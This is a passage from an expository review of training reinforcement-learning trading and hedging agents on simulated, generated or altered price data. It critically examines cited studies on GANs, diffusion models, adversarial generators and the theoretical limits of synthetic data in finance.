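Even this finding is uncertain, because Gelissen and Yuan state the amount of training only for the mixed scheme. Under that scheme, average turnover fell from 0.93 in episodes 1–50 to 0.63 in episodes 951–1,000. If the historical-only agents trained for fewer episodes, that alone might explain why they traded more. If they trained for as many, they went through each historical path about 17 times, compared with 7 in the mixed scheme. The historical-only agents probably also relied on the simulator, since it supplies the outcomes for the risk penalty.

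The mixed agents' main result may also be partly due to lucky selection, because they had the highest growth of the seven variants that the researchers compared on the test months. When the researchers kept the mixed training but gave the agents extra information from the vine, the certainty equivalent fell to between 25% and 31%. These drops were larger than the 0.9-point difference between mixed and historical training.

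The ten mixed agents also chose quite different portfolios. On average, each agent's short positions were worth about 20% of its portfolio, but the figure fell to 3% when the ten portfolios were averaged, because one agent's short position in an asset cancelled another's long position. If the training paths had contained a strong pattern about which assets to short, the agents should have shorted the same ones more often.

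### An index future with three artificial regimes

An earlier study found a much larger advantage for simulated training, but on weaker evidence. In *Deep reinforcement learning on a multi-asset environment for trading*, Hirsa, Osterrieder and colleagues (2021) trained deep Q-learning agents to trade a futures contract on the S&P 500. An agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. Five years of real prices gave about 1,200 training days for a network with 64,521 parameters, so the researchers also trained agents on simulated prices.

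They used two simulators. One was geometric Brownian motion. The other was the *variance gamma* process, which runs Brownian motion on a random clock:

$$X_t=\theta\,G_t+\sigma\,W(G_t)$$

*W* is Brownian motion and *G* is the clock, whose speed varies at random around an average of one. On days when the clock runs fast, prices move more. θ determines whether large falls are more or less likely than large rises, and ν, the variance of the clock, controls how often extreme moves occur. Both simulators switched at random among rising, flat and falling market regimes, with parameters estimated from selected stretches of real prices.

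| Training data | Annual return after costs | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prices | −4.4% | −0.27 | 0.50 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Variance gamma | 7.3% | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The index has a different Sharpe ratio in the first row, so the agent trained on real prices was apparently tested on different dates. The variance gamma agent also trained on 50 paths rather than one history, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a different kind of data. Hirsa and colleagues call their results preliminary. Much of the variance gamma agent's profit came from 2012 to 2014, and they suspect overfitting.

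They credit its success to fat tails, but their parameters make this doubtful. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme moves, is zero for a normal distribution and 16 for the S&P 500 in Gelissen and Yuan's data. If ν is in years, like the other annualised figures, the random clock raises the excess kurtosis of daily returns by only 0.2 to 0.3 within each regime. The two simulators probably produced very similar paths, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.41 may be mostly luck.

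Each of the three regimes is based on a plausible stretch of history, but together they produce a market that falls by about 6% a year on average, while the real index rose. With the stated switching probabilities, the simulated market spends a third of its time in each regime, and their yearly drifts are 25.4%, 1.6% and −44.0%.

Hirsa and colleagues also gave the agent more real data, the returns of 25 futures contracts in stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. The three versions had Sharpe ratios of 0.07, −0.22 and 0.08 after costs, and none beat the index. Adding indicators without adding price paths makes memorisation easier, and the extra returns enlarged the agent's observations from 180 numbers to 4,500 while it still traded one contract with one history.

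### Surrogate series and the number of paths

Another way to simulate returns is to scramble the timing of real ones. In the Imperial College London dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Filos (2018) used a Fourier transform to split each stock's returns into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude and a phase, which is its starting position. Filos kept the amplitudes, drew new phases at random and added the waves back together.

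The new series has the same average, variance and autocorrelation as the original. It loses the original's calm and turbulent stretches, which depend on how the phases line up. Filos drew the phases separately for each stock, so the correlations between stocks disappeared as well. Shifting all the stocks' phases by the same random amounts would have preserved them.

Training on these series before real prices helped very little. The Sharpe ratio of Filos's best agent on American stocks rose from 2.72 to 2.77, and that of a simpler agent rose from 2.29 to 2.33. The index scores 1.95 on the same scale, so these are not ordinary annual ratios. Teaching the best agent to copy a classical portfolio optimiser beforehand had helped more, raising its ratio from 2.53 to 2.72. The dissertation doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, and a gain of 0.05 could easily be chance.

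Drawing more paths from the same simulator soon stops helping. Du (2025), in *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading*, added simulated copies of a stock dataset when training a forecasting model, and the benefit levelled off at about two copies. The model was trained by supervised learning and tested on a market simulated by geometric Brownian motion. *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models* (2025) reports a similar limit for reinforcement learning. Starting from 40 original paths, the agent improved most with 40 added paths and less with 360.

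### Pairs of stocks

A simulator should help most when the researcher knows which pattern the agent ought to learn, as in pairs trading. Visa and Mastercard, for example, are similar companies, and the gap between their share prices, the *spread*, tends to return to its usual level. When the spread moves away from that level, a trader can buy the relatively cheap share, bet against the relatively expensive one and wait for the spread to return.

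Petre-Luca (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, built a simulator around this pattern. The spread *s* follows

$$s_t=\theta(1-\phi)+\phi\,s_{t-1}+e_t$$

where θ is its usual level and φ sets how slowly it returns there. For Visa and Mastercard, half of any deviation disappears in about 16 days. The shocks *e* have fat tails, and the market occasionally enters a turbulent state in which the spread returns more weakly or not at all. Petre-Luca estimated these parameters from prices for 2016–2019 and varied them at random in every episode. The half-life, for instance, could be anywhere from half to twice its estimated value. The agents therefore never saw the same path twice.

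One kind of PPO agent always had to hold the two shares in the proportions of a pairs trade and chose only the direction and size. Another could hold any mix of the two. Petre-Luca tested both on real prices from 2020 to 2023, against a rule that opens a trade when the spread is two standard deviations from its recent average and otherwise keeps the money in cash. These are the Sharpe ratios, averaged over four training runs for the agents:

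| Pair and trading cost | Pairs-only agent | Free agent | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard, no cost | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Visa and Mastercard, 0.1% | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| McDonald's and Yum, no cost | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| McDonald's and Yum, 0.1% | −0.39 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The pairs-only agent lost to the rule every time. The free agent won once, though without costs it mostly held both shares and profited from the rising market. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5, so the individual gaps are weak evidence.

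The choice of pairs even favoured the simulator. Petre-Luca concentrated on the only two of eight candidate pairs whose spreads passed a statistical test for returning to their usual level in both periods. Nobody could have known in 2019 which pairs would pass in the later period. For most of the others, an agent trained on the simulator would have learned a pattern that the later market did not have.

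The pairs-only agent did poorly, and memorisation cannot explain why. It correctly learned to bet that the spread would fall when it was high and rise when it was low, but it hardly ever stopped trading. It kept about 80% of its money in the two shares, which earned no interest in the thesis, and so gave up about 4 percentage points of the 5% a year it could have earned in cash. Further training barely improved its results on fresh simulated paths, so it had not learned to trade well even in the simulated market built for it.

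## Training on neural and adversarial generators

Petre-Luca had to decide in advance how the spread between two shares behaves. A neural generator instead learns from recorded prices what a plausible path looks like and then produces new ones, so it may pick up patterns that no researcher thought to include. But it has to fit far more parameters than a GARCH model to the same amount of history.

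### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of model that Sun and Lyuu used to choose settings for trading rules, consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a price path. The other network, *D*, receives both recorded and generated paths and gives each one a score for realism. Masi, Coletta and Bartolini (2026), in *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework*, use the Wasserstein version, which is more stable to train. Its second network is known as the critic, and its objective is

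$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D(G(z))\right]$$

where *x* is a recorded path. Suppose recorded paths have an average score of 3 and generated ones an average of 1. Training the critic widens this gap by making the score depend on whatever still separates the two groups, such as a lack of volatility clusters in the generated paths. Training the generator narrows the gap again by changing its output in the direction that raises the score. The two steps alternate until, ideally, no difference remains for the critic to use.

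One score for a whole path gives the generator little guidance about how each day should follow from the last. TimeGAN, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, adds this guidance. An embedding network compresses each day's data into a short code, and a recovery network turns codes back into data. The generator produces sequences of codes, which a discriminator compares with the codes of real sequences. TimeGAN also trains by predicting each code in a real sequence from the codes before it. Masi and colleagues object that TimeGAN produces only short sequences of a fixed length and takes a lot of computation to train.

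### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a recorded path *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number *t* rises, often to 1,000, ᾱ falls from nearly one to nearly zero, until almost only noise remains. The network takes the noisy path and *t* as inputs and estimates the noise ε, with squared error as its loss.

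Suppose one day's return is 2 standard deviations, the noise is −1 and ᾱ is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise correctly, it can recover the return as (1.0 + 0.6)/0.8 = 2. It can't work out the noise from the value 1.0 alone, so it also uses the rest of the path. A return of 2 is more likely if the neighbouring days are also volatile, so the network has to learn how volatility clusters.

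To produce a new path, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

### Copies, repetition and missing crashes

Ten years of daily prices contain 2,441 windows of 60 days, but at most 41 that don't overlap. A generator can fail in several ways with so little data.

A neural generator can copy its training paths, and training an agent on those copies amounts to historical replay. A GAN's objective does not penalise copying, because the critic cannot distinguish exact copies from the recorded paths. A diffusion model has the same weakness. If it fitted its training paths perfectly, its best estimate of the original path would be an average of those paths, weighted towards the ones closest to the noisy input. Near the end of the denoising process, when little noise is left, almost all the weight would fall on a single recorded path, and the model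 would output a copy of it. Diffusion models produce new paths only because they don't fit the training data perfectly.

A generator can also produce too little variety. In *mode collapse*, a GAN produces mostly a few kinds of path that score well. Tanaka, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion model with two GANs on minute-by-minute prices of Japanese shares in *CoFinDiff*. They requested 200 versions of a very volatile day on which a share falls by about 10%. The average distance between two versions was 26 for one GAN, 33 for the other and 52 for the diffusion model. They don't report this distance for real days, so it is unclear how much variety would be realistic.

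Extreme moves are the hardest to learn because the data contain so few of them. Doubling the size of a large share-price move typically makes it about 8 times rarer, whereas a normal distribution makes crashes almost impossible, as in geometric Brownian motion. A neural generator starts from normally distributed noise. Unless its output can change ever more steeply as the noise grows, its most extreme returns will eventually become rarer with size about as fast as in a normal distribution. Theoretical work on diffusion models often assumes that the data have thin tails. *Diffusion Models for Adaptive Sequential Data Generation* (2026) proves error bounds for generated sequences, but only for data whose tails are about as thin as those of a normal distribution.

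For ordinary trading days, the results are better than this suggests. Tanaka and colleagues found that Toyota's shares had an average excess kurtosis of 7.0 in the real data, 5.2 in the diffusion model's data, and 5.4 and 4.3 in the GANs' data. A GARCH model produced only 0.2, but it used normal shocks and textbook parameters not fitted to Toyota. To make extreme days more common in the training data, the researchers repeated the days with the largest price changes several times, which gives known crashes more weight but adds no new ones.

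### Real and generated prices in a hedging task

Tanaka and colleagues also tested whether their generated paths were useful for hedging a call option. A bank that has sold a call option must pay out if the share ends above an agreed price, and it can protect itself by holding some of the shares. In the test, a neural network decided how many shares to hold during a 300-minute trading day. Like a reinforcement-learning agent, the network learns a trading policy from price paths and could memorise them, although this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

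The researchers trained the same network on either real or generated paths, using the same learning rate for every data source, which made the comparison fair. On all the test days from 2021, the network trained on real data did best. One measure of the bank's risk was 0.00571 with real data and 0.00609 with data from the diffusion model, about 7% higher. The real training data covered 11 companies over five years, or about 13,000 company-days, so real data was not severely scarce.

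The diffusion model did better when the researchers trained and tested only on days with rising prices, which they point out leaves less real data to train on. But a network trained only on rising days can learn simply to hold more shares, and nobody knows in the morning whether prices will rise. On very volatile days, the same risk measure was almost equal, at 0.00762 with generated data and 0.00768 with real data.

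The idea of using generated data for reinforcement learning is a few years older. Tanaka and colleagues cite *Synthetic data augmentation for deep reinforcement learning in financial trading* (Liu, Ventre and Polukarov, 2022) as an example of augmenting trading agents' training data. Later systems are designed to control what the generated data contain.

### An adversary that changes the economy

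*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on markets that a second agent makes as difficult as possible. The generator resembles TimeGAN, but it also receives 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. It uses these indicators, the recent market data and random noise to produce the market data that follow. An extra term in its loss discourages mode collapse by requiring different noise to give different paths.

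The second agent, the adversary, can shift the economic indicators. Its aim is to find the shifts that cost the trader most:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi^{\alpha}}\ V_{\pi}(s_t,b_t)$$

Here π is the trader's policy, π^α is the adversary's policy, *s* is the market observations, *b* is the trader's belief about the hidden state of the economy, and *V* is the trader's expected reward. The trader looks for the policy that does best against the most damaging adversary, rather than the one that does best on average. Training would be unstable if each side reacted only to the other's latest policy, so each trains against an average of the other's past policies, a method called fictitious self-play.

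The trader needs a belief because official statistics arrive late and it cannot observe the adversary's changes. A separate network produces this belief as a set of quantiles, for example a low, a middle and a high estimate. In theory, the belief is a distribution over the true economic indicators, but the network's training target is a five-day moving average, so in practice the belief is closer to a short-term market forecast with a margin of error.

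The adversary's scenarios can only be as realistic as the generator. If the adversary raises interest rates further than they ever rose in the training data, the generator has to extrapolate how markets would respond, and the trader learns to handle that extrapolated response.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on nine exchange-traded funds, which hold commodities, currencies or American stocks and trade like ordinary shares. The agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out, and it decided once a day. The training data ended in 2017, and the test covered 2021 to 2024. Against nine baselines, the full system had the highest return on seven of the nine funds. Buy and hold lost an average of 0.2% a year. The table averages the results over the nine funds for the versions that matter most here:

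| Agent | Generated data | Adversary | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | no | no | 9.7% | 0.97 | 25% |
| DQN with beliefs and self-play | no | no | 10.4% | 0.99 | 23% |
| The same with an adversary | no | yes | 8.9% | 0.89 | 21% |
| The same with a generator | yes | no | 12.0% | 1.16 | 23% |
| Full system without self-play | yes | yes | 9.1% | 0.98 | 25% |
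| Full system | yes | yes | 16.5% | 1.44 | 18% |

The comparison therefore included a plain agent and one with most of the same components as the researchers' own, both trained only on historical data. The researchers do not say whether they tuned these agents as carefully as their own.

The ablations only roughly separate the effect of extra data from that of the adversary. Adding the generator alone to the agent with beliefs and self-play raised its return by 1.6 percentage points, adding the adversary alone lowered it by 1.5, and adding both raised it by 6.1. But the adversary tested alone, in the third row, differs from the one in the full system. Without a generator, it has no simulated economy to change, so it disturbs the agent's observations instead. The experiment therefore can't show what the full system's adversary would do by itself.

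The evidence that extra data helps on its own is weak. The agent trained with a generator but no adversary beat its counterpart trained on historical data on only four of the nine funds, and one fund, which tracks the Japanese yen, accounts for about four fifths of the average difference. The generator-only agent's results on the British pound fund match those of an unrelated baseline to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

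The last two rows show that earnings depend heavily on the training method. When the researchers replaced self-play with a simpler method, the system earned slightly less than a plain DQN trained on historical data, even though it still had its generator and adversary.

Xia and colleagues report that the full system's lead over every baseline is statistically significant. Their test treats the nine funds as independent evidence, although three hold American stocks and the data for all nine cover the same years. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

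The results also call for caution because every learning agent in the study made money on every fund, 99 results in total, although buy and hold lost money on four of the funds. The tests on later prices described earlier show that such consistent success is unusual. The funds may have been easy to trade in those years, but a shared error, such as a leak of future prices, could produce the same pattern. The paper contains no direct evidence of such an error. Running the whole procedure on unpredictable artificial prices, as Nikolopoulos recommends, would help distinguish between these explanations.

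### Altering real prices

An overlapping group of researchers, Xia, Teng and colleagues (2026), takes a simpler approach in *History Is Not Enough*. They alter recorded prices instead of training a generator to replace them. Their program can add noise to a stock's prices, stretch them, or cut them into pieces and reorder them. It can also mix two stocks, for example by replacing part of one series with part of another. It then repairs impossible results, such as a closing price above the day's high, and blends the altered series with the original.

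A neural network called the planner chooses the alterations and their strength. It learns from the results of the model that uses the data:

$$\min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta';M_{\phi}(x)\big)$$

The inner step trains a model θ on *M*(*x*), the data after the planner φ has altered it. The outer step adjusts the planner so that the trained model does better on validation data.

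A scheduler sets the share of the data that is altered. The share grows as training proceeds and jumps when the validation loss stops improving, which is a common sign of overfitting. With one of the settings used, the share in the fifth round of training is about 8% if the loss is still improving and about 77% if it is not.

Most of the experiments concern forecasting. For the trading test, the researchers took a planner trained on a forecasting task and used it to train DQN and PPO agents on three American stocks. The agents could hold either a stock or cash.

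| Stock and algorithm | Total return, original / altered data | Sharpe ratio, original / altered data |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, DQN | 4.8% / 17.7% | 5.1 / 25.7 |
| McDonald's, PPO | 15.4% / 18.1% | 21.0 / 26.3 |
| IBM, DQN | 13.2% / 13.9% | 13.6 / 14.8 |
| IBM, PPO | −3.6% / −2.8% | −7.4 / −5.7 |
| Intel, DQN | 36.0% / 33.4% | 16.8 / 21.6 |
| Intel, PPO | 34.7% / 52.9% | 17.5 / 23.5 |

The Sharpe ratios are not on the usual annual scale, so they are useful only for comparing agents with each other. Training with altered data raised the ratio in all six cases and the return in five. The agents trained on history alone apparently had the same settings as the others, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of its kind. But the study tested both algorithms on the same prices for only three stocks, and it reports no variation between training runs.

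The table also has no buy-and-hold result. If the trading test covered the last fifth of the data, as the forecasting test did, it ran from about March 2019 to the end of 2023. McDonald's shares rose by roughly 60% in that time, far more than any agent earned trading them.

This test used only a small part of the system. The researchers stopped mixing stocks so that the agents would not receive extra data. They also replaced the scheduler with a fixed plan that altered no data for the first 200,000 steps, 5% for the next 100,000 and none after that. It is not obvious why such a small change would more than triple an agent's return on McDonald's stock, and luck in training is a plausible explanation.

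The ablations cover only forecasting, where mixing stocks generally reduced errors on cryptocurrency prices and the full system usually did better than randomly chosen alterations. Nobody trained the trading agents on randomly altered data, so we can't tell from their results whether the planner was useful or whether any small disturbance would have done as well.

### Realism and profit

Studies of generators usually report how realistic their data are. *History Is Not Enough* trained a classifier to tell real data from artificial data. The classifier beat guessing by 14 percentage points on the altered prices and by 42 to 50 points on data from seven neural generators. The altered prices had an advantage because they were made from real ones, and an exact copy of history would get a perfect score of zero while giving an agent nothing new to learn from.

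A more useful test is whether a model trained on the artificial data makes money on real prices. *CTBench* (Ang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on eight generators, using hourly prices of 452 cryptocurrencies from 2020 to 2024. The researchers trained each generator on 500 days of real returns and used its output to train a forecasting model. The model then traded on real prices for the next 30 days, buying the currencies with the highest predicted returns and, in some versions, betting against those with the lowest. The researchers then moved both periods forward and repeated the process.

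The diffusion model Diffusion-TS consistently ranked highest for forecasting but did poorly in trading. In the rising market of 2021, its forecasts were the most accurate, yet it lost money. TimeVAE, which compresses data into a few random variables and reconstructs the data from them, and COSCI-GAN were more profitable overall but less accurate.

Ang and colleagues suggest that Diffusion-TS smooths away the variation that a trader could exploit. The measure of accuracy may also contribute. Suppose hourly returns have a standard deviation of 1% and their predictable part has one of 0.05%. A model that always predicts zero then has an average squared error only 0.25% larger than a perfect forecaster's, but it gives a trader no way to choose between currencies. A generator can therefore lose the entire signal and still lead to forecasts with a low average squared error.

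This comparison measures realism only indirectly, through the forecasts. It also leaves out trading fees, although the portfolios can change every hour. At the 0.03% fee that the benchmark uses elsewhere, trading half the portfolio every hour would cost 8,760 × 0.5 × 0.03% ≈ 131% of its value a year. Including fees could change the ranking of the generators a lot.

The benchmark included the same forecasting model trained only on real returns, and the researchers describe its performance as strong. It did not include reinforcement-learning agents.

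In a second task, the generators reconstructed real returns, and a trading rule took positions that would profit if the differences between the real and reconstructed returns disappeared. A perfect reconstruction would therefore leave nothing to trade. The best generators in this task, KoVAE and LS4, were not the best in the first. Fourier-Flow did well in the first task but lost money in the second. These results suggest that a generator's usefulness depends on what the trader does with its output.

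### Paths that reveal the future too early

Artificial price paths can look almost perfect and still teach an agent the wrong policy. Suppose a real share costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 tomorrow, with equal probability. A generator produces the same paths, except that today's price is 100.01 before a rise and 99.99 before a fall. The difference is too small to see on a chart, but an agent trained on the generated paths can learn to use it to predict every move. That doesn't help in the real market, where today's price is 100 before both rises and falls.

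In *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection*, Aghapour, Bayraktar and Yuan (2025) designed a diffusion model for this problem. It generates each day of a path using only the days before it. They measure the model's error with the *adapted Wasserstein distance*, which compares both the paths of two markets and what an investor could know at each point. In the example above, the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the real and generated markets is tiny, but the adapted distance is large.

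They prove that a policy trained on generated paths carries over to the real market if this distance is small. Let *P* be the real market, *Q* the generated one and *v* the value of a policy, defined as its expected gain minus a penalty for variance. If a policy φ comes within ε of the best possible value in the generated market, then

$$v(P;\phi)\ \ge\ v^{*}(P)-\varepsilon-C\cdot\mathcal{AW}(P,Q)$$

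where *v*\* is the best possible value and 𝒜𝒲 is the adapted distance. The constant *C* depends, among other things, on how sharply the policy's positions change when prices change slightly. A policy that has memorised its training paths can switch from buying to selling because of a tiny difference in its observations, so its *C* can be enormous and the guarantee can become meaningless. The theorem therefore protects smooth policies much better than memorised ones.

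The researchers first tested the generator on an artificial market with a known formula and normally distributed shocks. After training on 6,400 observations, equivalent to about 25 years of daily data, the generator closely matched the true distribution. Real returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution.

They then trained a portfolio agent on generated paths, using an algorithm similar to TD3. On real prices, it had higher returns and better risk-adjusted returns than the S&P 500, an equal-weight portfolio and a mean-variance portfolio based on historical data. A mean-variance portfolio based on the generator also beat all three. None of these benchmarks is a reinforcement-learning agent trained on history alone, so the agent's lead could come from its learning algorithm as well as from the generated paths. Only training the same agent on the recorded prices would separate the two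 effects.

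## Theory: what synthetic data cannot add

Resampling, statistical simulators and neural generators can produce as many price paths as an agent needs, which makes any single path hard to memorise. But they all draw on the same short record of real prices. If that record misrepresents the market, the artificial paths usually will too, and an agent can learn to exploit the error.

### An error that more samples cannot remove

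Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, state this limit formally. Let θ be some property of the market, such as its average return or the correlation between two stocks. A researcher fits a generator to *n* real observations, and in the generator's output the same property has the value θ̃. The generator's error is

$$a_n=\tilde\theta_n-\theta$$

Cetingoz and Lehalle assume that this error shrinks as a power of *n*, the amount of real data, for example in proportion to 1/√*n*. Generating more paths therefore does not reduce it.

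The researcher now draws *ñ* synthetic observations and uses them to estimate the property. The estimate *U* settles around θ̃, not around θ. The probability that it falls within a distance *b* of the truth is approximately

$$P\left(|U-\theta|\le b\right)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(a_n+b)\sqrt{\tilde n}}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(a_n-b)\sqrt{\tilde n}}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *s* measures how much the synthetic observations vary. The proof covers averages, variances, covariances and similar statistics. If the generator's error is larger than *b*, the probability falls to zero as *ñ* grows. If the error is smaller than *b*, the probability rises to one, so a large synthetic sample does no harm when the generator is accurate enough.

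An average estimated from synthetic data is biased from the first synthetic observation, although Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that generating too much data introduces a bias. The expected squared error, *a*² + *s*²/*ñ*, only falls as the sample grows. The danger is that a large sample makes the estimate look precise while the bias remains. A small sample scatters widely, so the researcher can at least see that the estimate is uncertain.

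A rule of thumb from statistics is to generate about as much data as the original sample contains, which keeps the scatter realistic. The rule suits trading agents badly, because an agent can memorise ten synthetic years as easily as ten real ones. Researchers can train the agent on many more synthetic paths, as long as they don't treat the stable training results as evidence about the real market.

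### What ten years reveal about the average return

Suppose stocks have a volatility of 16% a year and truly earn 4% a year more than cash. Over ten years, the recorded average has a standard error of 16%/√10, or about 5 percentage points, so a record showing 9% would be unremarkable. A researcher fits a simulator to that record, and simulated stocks then earn 9% more than cash. The table shows how well different amounts of synthetic data estimate the true 4%:

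| Synthetic years | Standard error in the simulation | Chance of landing within 2 points of the truth | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.06 points | 19% | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 1.60 points | 3% | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.16 points | almost none | 5.0 points |

After 10,000 synthetic years, the average appears accurate to within 0.16 points but is still 5 points too high. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 256 years of real data.

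An agent trained on these paths learns to profit from a return that is partly luck. Without trading costs, an investor with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 0.04/(3 × 0.16²) ≈ 52% in stocks. On the simulated paths, the best share is 117%, which requires borrowing. In the simulator, this portfolio is worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed 5.3% a year above cash. In the real market, it is worth −0.6%, so the investor would do better holding only cash.

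The error grows when the agent can choose among assets. If ten independent assets all have the same true return, the highest of their ten recorded averages will be about 1.54 × 5.06 ≈ 7.8 points too high. A simulator fitted to these averages turns one asset's past luck into a permanent advantage, so the agent learns to favour that asset.

A plain bootstrap has the same weakness, whatever the block length. In the circular and stationary versions, every recorded day is equally likely to fill each place in a new path, so a path's expected average return equals the recorded average. Individual ten-year paths vary around that average by about 5 points. This spread indicates how large the error in the recorded average could be, but not its direction. An agent that maximises its average reward over all the paths makes little use of the spread.

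Volatility is much easier to estimate than average returns. If daily returns were independent and normally distributed, ten years of them would be enough to estimate a volatility of 16% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Fat tails and volatility clusters make the estimate less certain, but synthetic paths can still represent risk far more accurately than they represent average returns.

Cetingoz and Lehalle fitted their generator to about 12 years of daily returns for 433 large American stocks. A portfolio with equal amounts of each stock returned 19.9% a year in the training data, 19.9% on average in 100 synthetic samples, and 6.0% in the following 2.4 years. The first two figures match by design, because the generator uses each stock's recorded average. The later drop could be chance, since an average over 2.4 years has a standard error of about 12 points. But 95% of the synthetic averages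 lay between 14.7% and 26.2%. Independent daily returns with the same volatility would give a range about twice as wide over 12 years, so the synthetic samples made the average look more certain than it was.

### What long-short portfolios need

A generator's error also depends on what its training rewards. A *long-short* portfolio buys some stocks and bets against others, so movements of the whole market largely cancel out. Suppose two similar stocks each have a volatility of 20% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. Their shared movement accounts for 95% of the total variance, and the difference between them for 5%. Training a generator to match the distribution of returns mostly rewards accuracy on the shared movement, but a trader who buys one stock and bets against the other earns money only from the difference.

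Cetingoz and Lehalle analyse this with principal components, which split returns into uncorrelated movements. Mean-variance optimisation sizes the position in each component by dividing the component's expected return by its variance. In the example, the same expected return therefore leads to a position 19 times as large in the difference as in the shared movement. If the generator gives the difference half its true variance, the position in it doubles.

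Standard training prioritizes the large movements. Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem showing that, when returns are normally distributed, the best linear generator that turns *k* random numbers into returns reproduces only the *k* components with the largest variance.

Training a simple GAN on S&P 500 stocks produced a similar pattern. During the first half of training, the generated covariances quickly approached the real ones, but the minimum-variance portfolios calculated from the generated data did not resemble those calculated from the real data. The portfolios improved later and more slowly than the covariances.

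To avoid this, their own generator models 16 common factors separately from each stock's remaining movements. It rescales the factors first so that large ones don't dominate training.

### A test with mean reversion

They tested this generator on a long-short strategy that profits when recent price gaps close. The strategy ranks the 433 stocks by their returns over a certain number of past days, buys the worst fifth and bets against the best fifth. They ran it on 100 histories from a block bootstrap with 63-day blocks and 100 histories from the generator, without trading costs. These are some of the Sharpe ratios, with medians for the two synthetic methods:

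| Days used for ranking | Training data | Bootstrap | Generator | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 61 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.58 |

The bootstrap mostly reproduced the Sharpe ratios of the training data, but nearly all of the profit at 5 and 21 days disappeared in the generator's data. This is probably because the generator draws the part of each stock's return not explained by common factors independently each day, so a stock that has fallen for reasons of its own has no tendency to recover. When the strategy only bought stocks, the two methods gave similar results, because most of the profit then came from the rising market.

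The bootstrap's medians were closer to the later results for 12 of the 16 ranking periods listed. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a Sharpe ratio measured over 2.4 years has a standard error of about 0.65 and neighbouring ranking periods lead to similar trades.

Since nobody knows the strategy's true Sharpe ratio in the real market, Cetingoz and Lehalle propose a test in a market where the truth is known:

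1. Treat the trained generator as the real market, and use very long samples to calculate the strategy's true Sharpe ratios in it.
2. Draw 12 years of data from this market.
3. Train a second generator of the same design on those 12 years.
4. Compare the strategy's results on the second generator's output with the true values.

| Days used for ranking | True value | 12-year sample | Bootstrap | Second generator |
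|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| 61 | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.61 |

They conclude that this type of generator can recover patterns over short periods but is probably unsuitable for periods longer than a month. The figures support the conclusion about longer periods better than the one about short periods, because at 1 and 5 days the bootstrap came closer to the truth than the second generator did.

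At 13 days, the second generator came very close to the true Sharpe ratio even though its training sample was badly misleading. But the first generator, trained on real prices, had also produced a Sharpe ratio near zero at 13 days. A design that gives roughly zero for any training data will be right whenever the true value is near zero. Cetingoz and Lehalle therefore offer the test only as a way to reject bad generators.

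### Hedging agents that speculate

False profit opportunities are easiest to spot in *deep hedging*, which uses neural networks for the kind of option hedging that Tanaka and colleagues tested. If such a network starts betting on price rises, it is no longer only hedging.

Some opportunities come from defects in the simulator. An option to buy a share at 100 is always worth at least as much as an option to buy it at 105 on the same date. If a simulator prices the first option below the second, an agent can buy the first, sell the second and keep the difference without risk. In *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation*, Wiese, Wood and colleagues (2021) designed a simulator that cannot produce such errors because, they note, hedging agents easily exploit them.

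Errors in average returns are harder to rule out. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model trained on data from 2015 to 2021 may learn that owning call options on the S&P 500 is a winning strategy. The pattern is in the data, but the agent then relies too heavily on it continuing at the same strength.

In a second paper from the same year, also titled *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues propose a remedy that they call removing the drift. It changes how much each simulated path counts in training:

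1. Generate many paths.
2. Train a trader that has nothing to hedge and only seeks profit, and record its gain *G* on each path after costs.
3. Give each path a weight proportional to e^(−λ*G*), where λ is the trader's risk aversion.
4. Train the hedging network on the weighted paths.

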